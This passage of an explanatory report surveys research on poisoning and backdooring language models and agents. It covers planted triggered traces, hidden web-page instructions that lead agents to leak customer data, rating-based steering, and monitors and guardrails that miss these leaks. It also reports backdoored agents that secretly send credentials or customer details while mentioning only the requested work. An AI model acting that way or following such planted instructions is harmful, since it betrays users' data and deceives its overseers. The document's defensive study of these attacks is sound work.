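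The order of the records also matters. When all the poisoned examples came first and 100,000 clean ones followed, the backdoor faded almost completely. Companies usually shuffle their data, so they don't get this benefit. Targeted correction was faster. The researchers took GPT-3.5-Turbo models that had learned to switch to German and trained them on German questions with English answers. About 100 of these examples brought the success rate below 30%. But the researchers already knew what behaviour to correct, while the retailer would first have to suspect that its assistant was too generous with refunds.

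A smaller study, *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025), supports the view that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the dataset. Its poisoned examples paired harmful requests with a one-word agreement. The threshold was about 50 examples for datasets of both 1,000 and 10,000 records, and for models with both 1 billion and 8 billion parameters.

### An agent that needed about a thousand

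A more demanding backdoor can take far more than fifty examples. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) needed about 20 times as many to train one into an agent that does software work by running commands. Once the date in its instructions reaches a chosen year, the agent also runs a command that sends the user's credentials to the attacker, and its reply mentions only the work the user asked for.

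The attacker in this study is a company or person who trains a model and publishes it, which gives them far more control than the reseller has. The experiment is still useful because the researchers varied the numbers of poisoned and clean conversations separately. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, 161 times, each time with 25 to 3,181 poisoned conversations and 795 to 3,181 clean ones. They counted the backdoor as installed if it worked on at least 90% of test requests containing the trigger.

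No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached that mark, even when they made up nearly half of the data. From about 1,000, installation became common but was never guaranteed. With 2,000 poisoned examples and 2,386 clean ones, the researchers trained four models that differed only in the random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of training. The backdoor worked 99.7%, 99.6%, 88.6% and 23.1% of the time. The final training losses were nearly identical, so a company watching its training curves could not have told the four models apart.

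The threshold of 750 is also less reassuring than it looks, because it depends on the 90% mark. The model that leaked credentials 88.6% of the time counts as a failed installation, although a company would want to know about a backdoor that worked even 10% of the time.

Pallakonda and colleagues conclude that whether the backdoor installs depends on the number of poisoned examples and not on their share of the data. Their data only partly supports the claim about share. The backdoor installed in none of the 18 runs where less than 15% of the data was poisoned, and in all four where more than 65% was. They emphasise that the installation rate dips in the middle, but it clearly rises with share overall. And because they never used more than 3,181 clean conversations, the poisoned share was at least 24% in any run with at least 1,000 poisoned examples. The experiment shows that a high share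 isn't enough when the number is low, but it can't show that 1,000 examples would still work among 500,000.

Clean data had another effect, which helped the attacker. It trained the agent to behave normally when the trigger was absent. When the clean conversations were at least as numerous as the poisoned ones, 31 of the 36 installed backdoors stayed inactive on nearly all requests without the trigger. When poisoned conversations outnumbered clean ones, only 7 of 27 did, and many of the agents leaked credentials on ordinary requests, which makes them much easier to catch.

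The threshold is probably higher in part because the agent has to reproduce an exact command and tie it to a small detail in its instructions. But agents don't always need so many examples. Researchers at the software company ServiceNow planted a backdoor in one with about 100. Poisoned pretraining data also seems to have less effect when the target is an agent's actions. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), a poisoning rate of 0.1% produced a backdoor that, after all the later training stages, fired at least once in 32 attempts on about 20% of prompts. At 0.01% and below, the trigger worked on at most 1.4% of prompts. Each of these low-rate results comes from a single training run.

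### When clean data makes the poison stronger

So far, clean data has either made little difference to whether a model learns a backdoor or helped the backdoor stay hidden. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that it can also supply what the model needs to learn the backdoor in the first place. (The name refers to the pseudoscientific belief that diluting a remedy makes it stronger.)

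Their main experiment relies on the fact that a language model can pick up traits from training data written by a copy of itself, even when the data doesn't visibly contain those traits. The researchers told Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue sequences of numbers for a user with a particular first name. They kept only the answers that were plain lists of integers. They trained a fresh copy of the model on 5,000 of these lists, and it never answered in German, with or without the name.

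Next, they mixed the same 5,000 lists with 100,000 lists that the ordinary model had written for other users. The new copy answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt contained the name, and never otherwise. A model trained on the 5,000 lists alone for just as many steps still produced no German, so longer training doesn't explain the result. Even training on 100,000 poisoned lists without clean data produced German at most 4% of the time.

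The effect also appeared in an experiment that used bird names rather than hidden traits in numbers. Each poisoned example paired a request for a bird species with a now-obsolete name from an 1838 book. After training on 600 of these, Qwen3-8B gave answers in a nineteenth-century style 8.1% of the time when the prompt contained the trigger. With 20,000 modern bird names added to the training data, the figure was 71.9%. The researchers admit that the software they used to classify the style was lenient, but they used it for both models.

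In a third experiment, closer to a company's concerns, the poisoned examples showed an assistant gaming a task's criteria under instructions to care only about passing the grading. After training on these examples alone, 6.7% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned under the same instructions, compared with 4.3% without this training. When the examples made up 20% of the data and honest answers the rest, the rate rose to 15.7% under those instructions but stayed at 4.5% under an ordinary instruction to be helpful.

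### Why the contrast matters

Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a toy model. Every poisoned list contains both a task (continuing a sequence of numbers) and a trigger (the name), and either could account for the German trait. The toy model uses ridge regression, which fits the data while penalising large coefficients, so it favours the explanation that needs the smallest change. The task takes up most of each example and the name very little, so attaching the trait to the task requires a smaller change. Ordinary questions don't involve sequences of numbers, so the trait never appears in the answers to them.

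Clean lists rule out that explanation. They contain the same task without the trait, which leaves the name as the only thing that can account for it. If L is the fraction of the trait that appears on ordinary prompts with the trigger, the toy model gives:

L = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + q·m))

The dataset has p poisoned examples and m clean ones. The value q measures how closely the clean examples match the poisoned task, from 0 for nothing in common to 1 for an exact match. The constants a and c measure how strongly the penalty resists attaching the trait to the task and to the trigger, respectively, and c is much larger than a.

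The researchers use a = 50 and c = 1,500 as illustrative values. With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean data, L is then about 3%. Adding 100,000 matching clean examples raises it to 76%, but adding 100,000 unrelated ones (q = 0) leaves it at 3%. The experiments fit this pattern, since the German disappeared when the researchers replaced all the clean lists of numbers with general instructions.

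The term c/p also explains why an attacker still needs a minimum number of examples. With 100 poisoned examples and the same constants, L can't exceed about 6%, however much clean data there is. In the experiment with 100,000 clean lists, Qwen3-8B began to learn the trait from about 500 poisoned ones. Adding clean data began to weaken the backdoor once a batch, the records used for one training step, contained fewer than one poisoned example on average. The toy model doesn't cover that case, and it can't explain why another model learned the trait from 50,000 poisoned lists with no clean data.

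These results are a problem for any check that evaluates examples one at a time. Such a check would rate a list of numbers the same in both datasets, although the list is nearly harmless in one and part of a working backdoor in the other. A company could also train a test model on a suspicious batch alone, find nothing wrong, and add the batch to its main dataset, where the ordinary records provide the contrast the backdoor needs. A better test would be to train one model on the full dataset and another on the dataset without the batch, then compare them on prompts that share some feature with the batch, such as its customers' names or products.

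No one knows how often this happens in practice. Apart from the image classifier in a side experiment, the models were small, and the researchers built the poisoned data themselves. In several earlier studies that Clarke and colleagues discuss, poisoned examples worked well on their own. Clean data can also weaken an attack, for example when honest ratings dilute false ones in preference tuning.

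### Careless selection and larger models

*Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen, Murphy and colleagues, 2025) includes a case with no attacker, which the researchers call imperfect curation. A company wants a politically balanced assistant for editing news articles, but the articles it collects lean to one side on some subjects. The researchers simulated this with a dataset of 5,000 examples. At most 2% were hostile answers to questions about Joe Biden, and the rest were passages from books.

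GPT-4 and GPT-4o scored close to the maximum for bias after five passes through the data. This fits the earlier point about triggers. A subject that is rare in the data can work like a trigger even though nobody chose it as one, and the books presumably contained very little about Biden that could have contradicted the hostile answers.

Every dataset in this study had 5,000 examples, so 2 per cent was always 100 examples. The study therefore can't separate the effect of the number of bad examples from the effect of their share. It mainly tested whether larger models learn bad behaviour more easily. Across 24 open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, they generally did. Google's Gemma-2 family was an exception, as its larger models were probably less susceptible. For a backdoor that inserted insecure code from a certain year onwards, Bowen and colleagues call their evidence on size suggestive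 but inconclusive.

These models date from 2024 or earlier, and later findings are mixed. Souly and colleagues regard their results as consistent with Bowen's, since their larger models learned the backdoor from the same number of documents despite reading much more clean text. But they changed model size and the amount of data together, so they can't isolate the effect of size. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) reports evidence to the contrary. After ordinary fine-tuning, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the bias it had picked up in pretraining, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion kept less than 15%.

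The two findings don't necessarily conflict. Bowen and colleagues measured how readily models learn from bad fine-tuning data, while the propaganda study measured how well poison introduced earlier survives later fine-tuning. The propaganda study's models are also tiny by current standards. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) adds that a model's sensitivity changes during training, so size alone wouldn't determine how sensitive it is. A retailer choosing between a small and a large base model shouldn't expect either one to protect it.

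### The retailer's 100 conversations

The published thresholds give no clear answer about the reseller's chances.

| Experiment | What the model learned | Measure of success | Poisoned examples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues, pretraining | Gibberish after a trigger | Clearly garbled text | 250 (100 failed) |
| Souly and colleagues, GPT-3.5-Turbo | Switching to German | More than 80% of tests | 50 to 90 |
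| *The 'Sure' Trap* | Agreeing to harmful requests | Reliable agreement after the trigger | About 50 |
| Pallakonda and colleagues | A hidden command | At least 90% of tests | None below 750, often from 1,000 |
| Clarke and colleagues, with 100,000 clean lists | German, learned from lists of numbers | Trait starts to appear | About 500 |

The reseller has enough examples by the standard of the second and third rows but far too few by the standard of the last two. The poisoning rate of 0.2% doesn't help decide which standard applies, because Souly and colleagues succeeded at lower rates and Pallakonda and colleagues failed at rates more than 200 times higher. Filtering for complaints could raise the retailer's rate to 0.67%, but that may matter less than it seems, because the number of planted conversations stays at 100.

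The number of examples doesn't show how many times the model trains on each one. Training on 100 conversations means 100 exposures in one pass and 500 in five. Souly and colleagues made one pass in their fine-tuning, Pallakonda and colleagues made two, Bowen and colleagues made five, and Clarke and colleagues usually made ten in the German experiment. A threshold from one study therefore doesn't apply directly to another, even if the learning rate is the same.

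It also matters which examples the attacker plants. Muhamed, Diab and colleagues (2026), in *Pick Your Poison*, tested three backdoors in a model with 8 billion parameters. They kept the model, the clean data and the number of poisoned examples fixed and changed only which poisoned examples they used. Success ranged from 3% to 80%. Most experiments pick poisoned examples at random, so they can badly underestimate what a careful attacker could do. Finding a strong set took the researchers a few hundred training runs, and the reseller can't test on the retailer's own model. But the reseller could also pick a strong set by luck. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports that some random selections of 22 examples produced a working backdoor and others didn't. Average success in that study rose from 31% with 15 poisoned examples to 94% with 24.

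In most of these experiments, the trigger was absent from the clean data, but the reseller's trigger is a product line that honest customers also complain about. That could help the retailer. Suppose the 50,000 conversations include 300 in which staff asked for a receipt before refunding that product. Each one contradicts what the reseller wants the model to learn, and the planted conversations are 25% of the relevant records, though only 0.2% of the dataset. If the product is new and has only five honest complaints, the planted share of the relevant records rises to 95%. For a company, the share within each subject is probably more useful than the share of the whole dataset.

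The retailer should therefore choose carefully which clean data it adds. Another 50,000 conversations about other products would halve the overall poisoning rate, but none of them would contradict the reseller's examples. If they show staff applying the receipt rule strictly, they might even help the model learn that this product is the exception. A few dozen correct refund conversations for every product line would be more useful, and the retailer could write them without knowing which line the reseller had chosen.

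However, the reseller wants something easier to learn than the hidden command in *SilentCall*. Staff already grant goodwill refunds sometimes, so the assistant only has to become a little more generous in one situation. The attack can also succeed less than 90% of the time and still be useful. If the assistant waives the receipt in one case out of five, the reseller can ask again under another name. A limit based on the published thresholds, such as accepting a dataset with fewer than 50 suspect records, would assume a higher success rate than the reseller needs.

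## Recorded agent work: the ServiceNow experiments

The reseller had to get each generous refund from a member of staff. An attacker may have an easier route into the training data if the company also trains on the work of AI agents. An agent reads web pages and tool outputs written by outsiders and acts on them, and the record of its work may become training data.

### Why companies train on traces

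A large model usually makes a better agent than a small one, but a task can take many steps, and the company pays for each. A small model is cheaper and can run on the company's own machines, but it handles agent work badly until it is trained. Companies usually train the small model, the student, on traces from a large model, the teacher, much as Amazon's distillation service trains a student on a teacher's answers.

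Training on recorded agent work improves small models enough to explain why companies do it. *Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, October 2025, since revised) reports results from simulated customer-service work. Most of the researchers work at ServiceNow, which sells software for automating office tasks. They used Qwen-2.5-72B, an open Alibaba model with 72 billion parameters, as the teacher. After training on clean traces, a student with 7 billion parameters completed 41.7% of the test tasks, up from 22.6%, and a student with 3 billion completed 36.8%, up from 9.0%.

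The teacher made ten attempts at each of 500 training tasks, with GPT-4o playing the customer. The researchers kept only the successful attempts, about 4,000 traces. A company has good reason to filter its traces this way, since it doesn't want the student to copy failures, but the filter does nothing to stop the attack.

### From a web page to the weights

Suppose the retailer's teacher agent is handling an exchange for a customer whose kettle leaks. It opens the supplier's product page to check which replacement fits the same base. An attacker has added text to the page that human visitors can't see but the agent receives. In that text, the attacker tells AI agents to send the customer's details to an outside address before they continue.

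The teacher sometimes obeys the hidden text. It sends the details, then returns to the exchange and completes it correctly, and the customer notices nothing. A script then checks whether the exchange went through and accepts the trace. If the hidden text had confused the teacher enough to make the exchange fail, the script would have rejected the trace. The malicious traces that survive are therefore the ones in which the teacher otherwise completed the exchange correctly.

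A trace is a series of pairs (o₁, a₁), (o₂, a₂), …, (o_T, a_T), where o is what the agent observed at a step and a is what it did next. Fine-tuning raises the probability of each recorded action given the observation, whether the action served the customer or the attacker. The student therefore learns to send customer details after a page like that one, just as it learns to look up an order after a customer gives an order number.

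The attacker can also put a trigger, such as a harmless-looking passage of text, next to the hidden instructions so that the student learns a backdoor.

### The experiments

Boisvert and colleagues tested three ways an attacker could compromise the model a company fine-tunes. An attacker who poses as a data vendor or uploads to a public repository can supply traces that are already poisoned. An attacker who controls a web page or a tool can poison the environment in which the company collects its own traces. An attacker who publishes models can offer a base model that already contains a backdoor. In each case, the attacker knows that the company will fine-tune on traces but doesn't know its training settings or clean data.

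The experiments used two benchmarks. In τ-bench, an agent serves simulated customers by calling tools that look up and change their orders. The main test has 115 retail tasks, and a smaller set covers an airline. In WebArena-Lite, an agent works through 165 tasks on test websites, such as finding an order in a shop's administration pages. The malicious action on τ-bench was a tool call that sent a customer's personal details to an outside server. On WebArena-Lite, the agent passed on what its user had asked it to do, which would usually be less damaging.

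The researchers measured the attack success rate and how often the agent completed its task. They repeated each τ-bench experiment three times and each web experiment twice.

The experiments involved no real customers or live systems. The web agents were also too weak to deploy. After training, they completed only about one task in six or seven, though Llama-3.1-8B had completed just 0.6% before training. The customer-service results are more useful to a company like the retailer, since an agent that completes 40% of such tasks might at least handle the easy ones.

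### Planted traces

For the direct attack on τ-bench, the researchers took ordinary traces, inserted the trigger into the result of a harmless tool call, and added the malicious call immediately after it. The table shows the results on the retail tasks.

| Poisoned traces | 3 billion parameters: tasks completed | 3 billion: attack success | 7 billion parameters: tasks completed | 7 billion: attack success |
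|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 9.0% | – | 22.6% | – |
| 0% | 36.8% | – | 41.7% | – |
| 5% | 33.0% | 47.0% | 35.4% | 99.7% |
| 25% | 34.5% | 99.7% | 36.5% | 100% |
| 50% | 29.6% | 100% | 39.1% | 100% |

The larger student learned the backdoor from less poison, which agrees with what Bowen and colleagues found in most of the model families they tested.

At lower poisoning rates, attack success rose abruptly. On τ-bench, 40 poisoned examples had no effect, 80 gave a success rate of about 1%, and 100 gave 97%. According to the original abstract, poisoning 2% of the traces is enough for a success rate above 80%. That can't be true of this experiment if the dataset had about 4,000 traces, because 80 examples would already be 2%, and the attacker needed slightly more than that.

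Because the threshold is so abrupt, it is hard to judge the value of a partial clean-up. Removing 20 of 100 poisoned traces would have almost eliminated this backdoor, while removing 100 of 200 would probably have achieved very little. A company that finds and deletes some bad traces doesn't know which case it is in.

The poisoned agents perform better than the baseline, as Boisvert and colleagues stress, so a company looking at task success would be pleased with them. But that baseline is the model before any fine-tuning. Compared with an agent trained on clean traces, the poisoned agents did slightly worse in every row of the table. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the differences are small relative to the measurement uncertainty, and a company whose data has been poisoned has no cleanly trained agent to compare with.

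The backdoor also spread to work that the poisoned traces didn't cover. The researchers tested the retail agents on airline tasks:

| Poisoned retail traces | 3 billion parameters: attack success on airline tasks | 7 billion parameters: attack success on airline tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.0% | 82.1% |
| 25% | 36.8% | 91.0% |
| 50% | 54.6% | 98.1% |

A company with a capable student model therefore can't assume that a poisoned batch from one department will affect only that department's tasks. At a poisoning rate of 5%, however, the 3-billion-parameter model leaked data in nearly half of the retail tests and almost never in the airline tests. A team that tested it only on airline work would have missed the backdoor even if the team had known the trigger.

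### Poison from the environment

An attacker who plants finished traces has to get the company to accept them. In the environment attack, the company produces the traces itself, using a teacher model it trusts.

On τ-bench, the attacker controlled one of the agent's tools, which seemed to log actions for compliance. Its output contained instructions to leak the customer's details, and the teacher treated them as a compliance requirement. On the websites, the researchers added the instructions to pages as hidden text while the teacher was exploring. The injection rate was 5% on τ-bench and 2.3% on the websites.

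| Benchmark | Attack success before training | Attack success after training | Tasks completed before training | Tasks completed after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, 7 billion parameters | 17% | 100% | 22.6% | 43.8% |
| WebArena-Lite, 8 billion parameters | 41% | 91.7% | 0.6% | 16.3% |

The attack begins with a prompt injection, and a teacher that never obeyed hidden instructions would leave nothing malicious for the student to copy. But prompt injection alone doesn't explain the results, because fine-tuning turned an attack that usually failed into one that nearly always worked. If the agents were merely following instructions on a page, they should have followed them about as often before training as afterwards.

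A teacher's occasional failures matter more when a company trains a student on its traces, because the student can become much more obedient to the attacker than the teacher was. For illustration, if a teacher meets hidden instructions in 1,000 tasks and obeys them in 10%, its 90% resistance rate is mediocre but tolerable for some purposes when the teacher itself is in use. But if it also completed the tasks in which it obeyed, it would supply 100 poisoned traces for training, and 100 planted traces were enough for a success rate of 97% on τ-bench.

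The remedies differ too, since removing the hidden text from the supplier's website doesn't change a student that has already trained on it. To find the affected traces, the company would need provenance records showing which pages and tools each trace used.

The high injection rate is the main reason for caution about these results. An injection appeared in one in twenty traces on τ-bench and about one in 43 on the websites. An attacker who controls a single page among the thousands that an agent visits would achieve a much lower rate. Boisvert and colleagues imagine an attacker who controls a large pool of websites. For the retailer, the more plausible attacker would be a supplier whose pages the agent opens whenever a customer returns one of its products, or the maker of a tool that the agent uses in every return.

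Collecting traces only from a short list of approved sites and tools would make the attack harder but wouldn't rule it out, since the compliance tool in the τ-bench experiment could easily have been on such a list.

### Screening the traces

A careful company would run a guardrail model over its traces before training. In the original version of the paper, Boisvert and colleagues tried two, LlamaFirewall from Meta and Granite Guardian from IBM. Both flagged poisoned samples about as often as harmless ones, or less often.

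Deleting what such a filter flags is no better than deleting traces at random. If p is the share of poisoned traces, d the share of these that the filter catches, and f the share of clean traces that it flags by mistake, the share of poison after filtering is:

p′ = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

When a filter flags poisoned and clean traces at the same rate (d = f), the poisoned share of the data stays the same (p′ = p). For example, if 200 of 4,000 traces are poisoned and the filter flags 30% of both kinds, it removes 60 poisoned traces and 1,140 clean ones. The company loses 30% of its data, and 5% of what remains is still poisoned. That leaves 140 poisoned traces, and the attack on τ-bench worked with 100.

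The revised paper extends the test to four guardrail models and reports a higher detection rate of 69.3%. Boisvert and colleagues calculate that 372 of 1,242 poisoned traces would remain, but the correct figure at that rate is about 381. They probably rounded the rate to 70% before multiplying, and the difference doesn't matter in practice. In another case, they calculate that 158 traces would remain. Both counts exceed the threshold of 100, but that threshold comes from τ-bench, and the web backdoor may have a different one.

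A detection rate near 70% is inadequate here because the attacker needs only a fixed number of malicious traces to get past the filter, as the experiments on dataset size suggested. An attacker who expects the company to catch 70% can plant about three and a third times as many traces as the attack needs. The filter does make the attacker do more work, and the extra traces give the company more chances to notice something odd about where they came from.

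Traces from a poisoned environment should be easier to catch than planted ones, because the hidden instructions stay in the record unless someone removes them. A planted trace needs only a harmless-looking trigger and an action. The researchers' trigger for the retail agents looked like routine administrative text, so a filter that searches for suspicious instructions would find nothing to flag in it.

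### Checking the agent at work

A company that misses poisoned training data might still detect the attack when the agent runs. Boisvert and colleagues had the same two guardrail models inspect each of the trained agent's observations and actions, and they stopped the task as soon as either model raised an alarm. The table shows how often the attack still succeeded.

| Agent and source of the poison | No guardrail | LlamaFirewall | Granite Guardian |
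|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, planted traces (50%) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| τ-bench, environment (5%) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Web, Llama, planted traces (50%) | 100% | 80.9% | 95.2% |
| Web, Qwen, planted traces (25%) | 100% | 93.9% | 95.2% |
| Web, Llama, environment (2.3%) | 91.7% | 84.6% | 92.7% |

The guardrails made no difference on τ-bench. The 92.7% in the last row is higher than the result without a guardrail, but the difference is presumably noise.

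The settings partly explain this failure. LlamaFirewall was set to detect attempts to override a model's instructions, insecure code and hidden characters. Granite Guardian was set to detect jailbreaks (prompts meant to defeat a model's safety training), unethical behaviour and harm. Sending a customer's name and address through a tool doesn't obviously fit any of these categories, and the retailer's agent may do so whenever it books a courier. The call is malicious only because nothing in the customer's request required it, and a guardrail that checks a single step can't detect that.

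The researchers also asked three versions of GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, to judge the agents' actions.

| Judge | Web: malicious actions caught | Web: false alarms | τ-bench: malicious actions caught | τ-bench: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 89.1% | 0% | 87.5% | 59.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 100% | 0% | 0% | 89.2% |
| GPT-5 | 29.1% | 0% | 23.1% | 34.3% |

GPT-5 mini judged the web agent perfectly, but for the customer-service agent it caught no malicious actions and flagged most of the legitimate ones. The full GPT-5 caught fewer malicious actions than the cheapest version in both settings. Boisvert and colleagues conclude that a judge's ability to recognise an attack depends on context, and that a useful monitor would have to compare each action with the user's goal and everything that happened before.

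They may be right, but the judges were given different instructions for the different benchmarks. The instructions for the web tasks told them to look for attempts to smuggle data out. The instructions for τ-bench didn't, even though that is what the backdoored agent did. Some of the poor performance on τ-bench may therefore come from the instructions. A company could easily write better instructions and could also choose a newer model, but it would still have to pay for a judgment on every action.

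The retailer knows which outside addresses its agent needs, such as those of couriers and payment firms. A stricter rule that blocks calls to all others could do more than either kind of model. It would have stopped any leak to an unknown server, whatever the trigger, but it offers less protection when the attacker controls an approved tool.

### Training again on clean data

If the company discovers or suspects a backdoor, it might hope that more training will remove it. A company that unknowingly downloads a compromised base model might hope the same.

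Boisvert and colleagues took agents trained on 50% poisoned data and fine-tuned them on clean data alone. The attack success rate stayed above 90% on τ-bench after fine-tuning on up to 5,000 clean examples, and near 100% on the websites after thousands. The agents also became better at their tasks, so a company would have seen the extra training as a success.

The researchers also tried training only a small LoRA add-on for the 7-billion-parameter model. With either 500 or 1,000 clean examples, the backdoor worked 100% of the time.

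These tests show that routine training doesn't remove the backdoor, but the training was mild. In the τ-bench runs that updated the whole model, the learning rate was a tenth of the rate used to plant the backdoor. Only 70 of the clean examples came from airline tasks, and the rest came from a public collection of tool-use conversations. The backdoor was also planted with a dataset that was half poisoned, and one planted with 100 traces might be less durable.

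The clean data presumably didn't show the trigger followed by the right behaviour either. Souly and colleagues got much better results with targeted correction, but they knew what to correct. Training for general good behaviour has a poor record as well. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) cites earlier work at Anthropic in which several kinds of safety training failed to remove backdoors.

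### Rewarding finished tasks

After fine-tuning on traces, many companies train the agent further with reinforcement learning. The simplest reward depends only on whether the agent finished the task, so it does not penalize a backdoor that lets the agent finish.

Suppose that when the trigger is present, the agent leaks data with probability q. It completes the task with probability r₁ if it leaks and r₀ if it doesn't. With a reward of 1 for a finished task and 0 otherwise, its average reward is:

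J = q · r₁ + (1 − q) · r₀

A small change in q changes the average reward at the rate dJ/dq = r₁ − r₀. A good backdoor doesn't interfere with the task, so r₁ and r₀ are equal, the derivative is zero, and the average reward is the same whether the agent always leaks or never does. If the leak wastes time or distracts the agent, r₁ falls below r₀ and training slowly discourages the leak. But if a compromised tool works properly only for agents that obey it, r₁ is higher than r₀ and training encourages the leak.

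All of this assumes that the trigger appears during reinforcement learning. If it doesn't, the agent never leaks during training, so even a penalty for leaks would never be applied.

Boisvert and colleagues argue on similar grounds that reinforcement learning of this kind is unlikely to remove the backdoor and may strengthen it. They acknowledge as a limitation that their study trained agents only by supervised fine-tuning. They suggest testing process reward models, which score the individual steps of a task, as a possible remedy. For the retailer, such a model would have to score sending a customer's details to a stranger as a bad step in an otherwise successful exchange. The GPT-5 models had difficulty making the same judgment on τ-bench.

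The potential damage grows with what the agent is allowed to do. The ServiceNow agents could only leak information, but companies also train agents that write and run software. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) discusses how poisoned datasets and model checkpoints can lead to remote code execution, where an attacker runs programs on someone else's machine.

### Looking for the backdoor in the weights

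The remaining option is to inspect the model itself. Boisvert and colleagues tested a method called Watch the Weights, which learns a model's normal internal activity and flags departures from it. It caught every malicious case, but it also flagged 97% of the harmless tasks on τ-bench and all of them on the websites, so its perfect detection rate means very little.

The researchers blame the examples of normal activity. On τ-bench, these came mostly from the public collection of tool-use conversations, and ordinary airline tasks looked strange by comparison. A company could get a better match by using its own traces, but it doesn't trust those records.

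In February 2026, Microsoft announced a backdoor scanner that relies on the tendency of backdoored models to memorise their poisoned examples, according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Develops Scanner to Detect Backdoors in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026). The scanner gets the model to reproduce memorised text and picks out suspicious fragments. It then tests whether these fragments affect the model as a trigger would, for example by drawing an unusual amount of the model's attention or by making the output much less random, and returns a ranked list of possible triggers. A company using the scanner doesn't need to know anything about the backdoor in advance or train another model.

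This is more promising for the retailer than waiting for the agent to misbehave, because with a likely trigger the data team would know what to search for in its records. The revised *Malice in Agentland* names the research behind the scanner as a starting point for detection methods suited to agents. But the scanner needs the model files, which a company may not have if it fine-tunes through a vendor's service. It also works best when the trigger always produces the same output. It would work fairly well on a hidden command that never changes, but probably less well on a leak that contains different customer details each time. The reseller's backdoor would be harder still to detect, because its trigger is the name of a real product line and its output is a polite approval worded differently for every customer.

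## User ratings and the feedback loop

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users can teach a model bad habits, even though the model wrote the answers being rated and even when there is no attacker. In the ServiceNow experiments, by contrast, the attackers wrote something that ended up in the training data, such as hidden text on a web page or a whole planted trace.

### From a click to a training example

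*Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024) describes the feedback buttons that ChatGPT had in May 2023. Users could rate an answer up or down, add a comment, or request a second answer and say whether it was better, worse or the same. OpenAI used such feedback on false answers, together with other comparisons, to train models that score answers. Those models helped make GPT-4 less likely than GPT-3.5 to invent facts.

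A company can turn the clicks into training data in several ways. It can copy the liked answers into a supervised fine-tuning set, as the retailer did with its five-star chats. If it has a liked and a disliked answer to the same question, it can use DPO, the preference-tuning method in Optimus. But users often rate one answer at a time, and Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) works with single ratings. For each rated reply y to a message x, KTO adjusts the weights to make this expression as small as possible:

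1 − σ( s · β · [ log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) − z ] )

Here s is 1 for a thumbs-up and −1 for a thumbs-down, and π, π₀ (the frozen copy), σ and β mean the same as in the DPO formula. z measures how far the model's answers to x have moved overall from the frozen copy's. The expression shrinks as a liked reply becomes more probable or a disliked one less probable.

Few users rate answers, so those who do have a lot of influence. BlenderBot 3's users rated about 4.5% of its messages. At that rate, 50,000 answers from the retailer's assistant would collect 2,250 ratings, and a reseller who added 200 more would supply about 8% of the total.

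### Steering without writing

A language model usually has some randomness in its answers, so the same question can get different replies. Suppose the retailer's assistant waives the receipt in one answer out of twenty. If a reseller asks 200 times, it gets about ten answers that waive the receipt. The reseller likes those ten and dislikes the rest. All 200 ratings push the assistant towards waiving the receipt, even though the assistant wrote every answer itself.

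*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) presents a more efficient method. The attacker can choose a message and a rating but can't edit the model's reply. They ask the model to pick at random between a correct answer and a false one, then like the reply whenever it gives the false one. In a stronger version, the attacker also includes the ordinary question whose answer they want to change, which helps the false answer carry over to normal conversations.

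A simplified calculation shows why the attack works best when the model gives the false answer about half the time. If the model gives that answer with probability p, the attacker can like it in a fraction p of attempts. Each like has an effect roughly proportional to 1 − p, because an answer that is already nearly certain can't become much more probable. The average effect per attempt is therefore roughly proportional to p(1 − p), which is largest at p = 0.5. At the reseller's 5%, it is about a fifth of that maximum.

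Models follow this kind of request fairly well. GPT-5 gave the false answer 43% of the time, and the study's two small models gave it 47% and 68% of the time. The researchers tested GPT-5 only on this step and did not train it on the ratings.

### What the ratings changed

The main experiments used Zephyr-7B-beta, an open model with 7 billion parameters. The standard training set had 2,000 rated examples, of which 200 were poisoned. The rest came from a public collection of ordinary feedback. Hillel and colleagues assembled the poisoned examples with a script, so no real users took part.

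The researchers tried to make the model treat invented animals as real, repeat false financial news, and write code that skips a standard check on the server it connects to. They tested the model with multiple-choice and open-ended questions.

| What the ratings favoured | Training method and data | Test | Poisoned answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented animals | KTO, 200 of 2,000 poisoned | Multiple choice | 51% |
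| Invented animals, with the ordinary question added | KTO, 200 of 2,000 | Multiple choice | 65% |
| False financial news | KTO, 200 of 2,000 | Multiple choice | 80.7% |
| Insecure code | KTO, 200 of 2,000 | Multiple choice | 53% |
| Insecure code | KTO, 200 of 2,000 | Open answers | 60% |
| Invented animals or false news | KTO, up to 2,000 of 5,000 | Open answers | Model kept to its earlier answers |
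| Invented facts, with the ordinary question added | KTO, 5,000 of 10,000 | Open answers | 16% |
| Invented animals | DPO, 200 of 2,000 | Multiple choice | 11% |
| Invented animals | DPO, 200 of 2,000 | Open answers | 5% |

Before the attack, the model chose the invented animal in 5% of the multiple-choice questions. The rise is large, but each question had only two options, so guessing would give 50%. At 51%, the model does about as well as guessing on questions it used to get right, and at 65% it moderately favors the false answer. The multiple-choice result for insecure code is also close to guessing. The figure for false news is higher, but the model already chose the false headline 34% of the time before the attack.

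The open questions are closer to how people use an assistant, and on these the attack mostly failed to plant facts, even with 2,000 poisoned examples in a set of 5,000. The comparison with multiple choice is imperfect because the researchers trained the models for open answers at a lower learning rate and for three passes instead of one.

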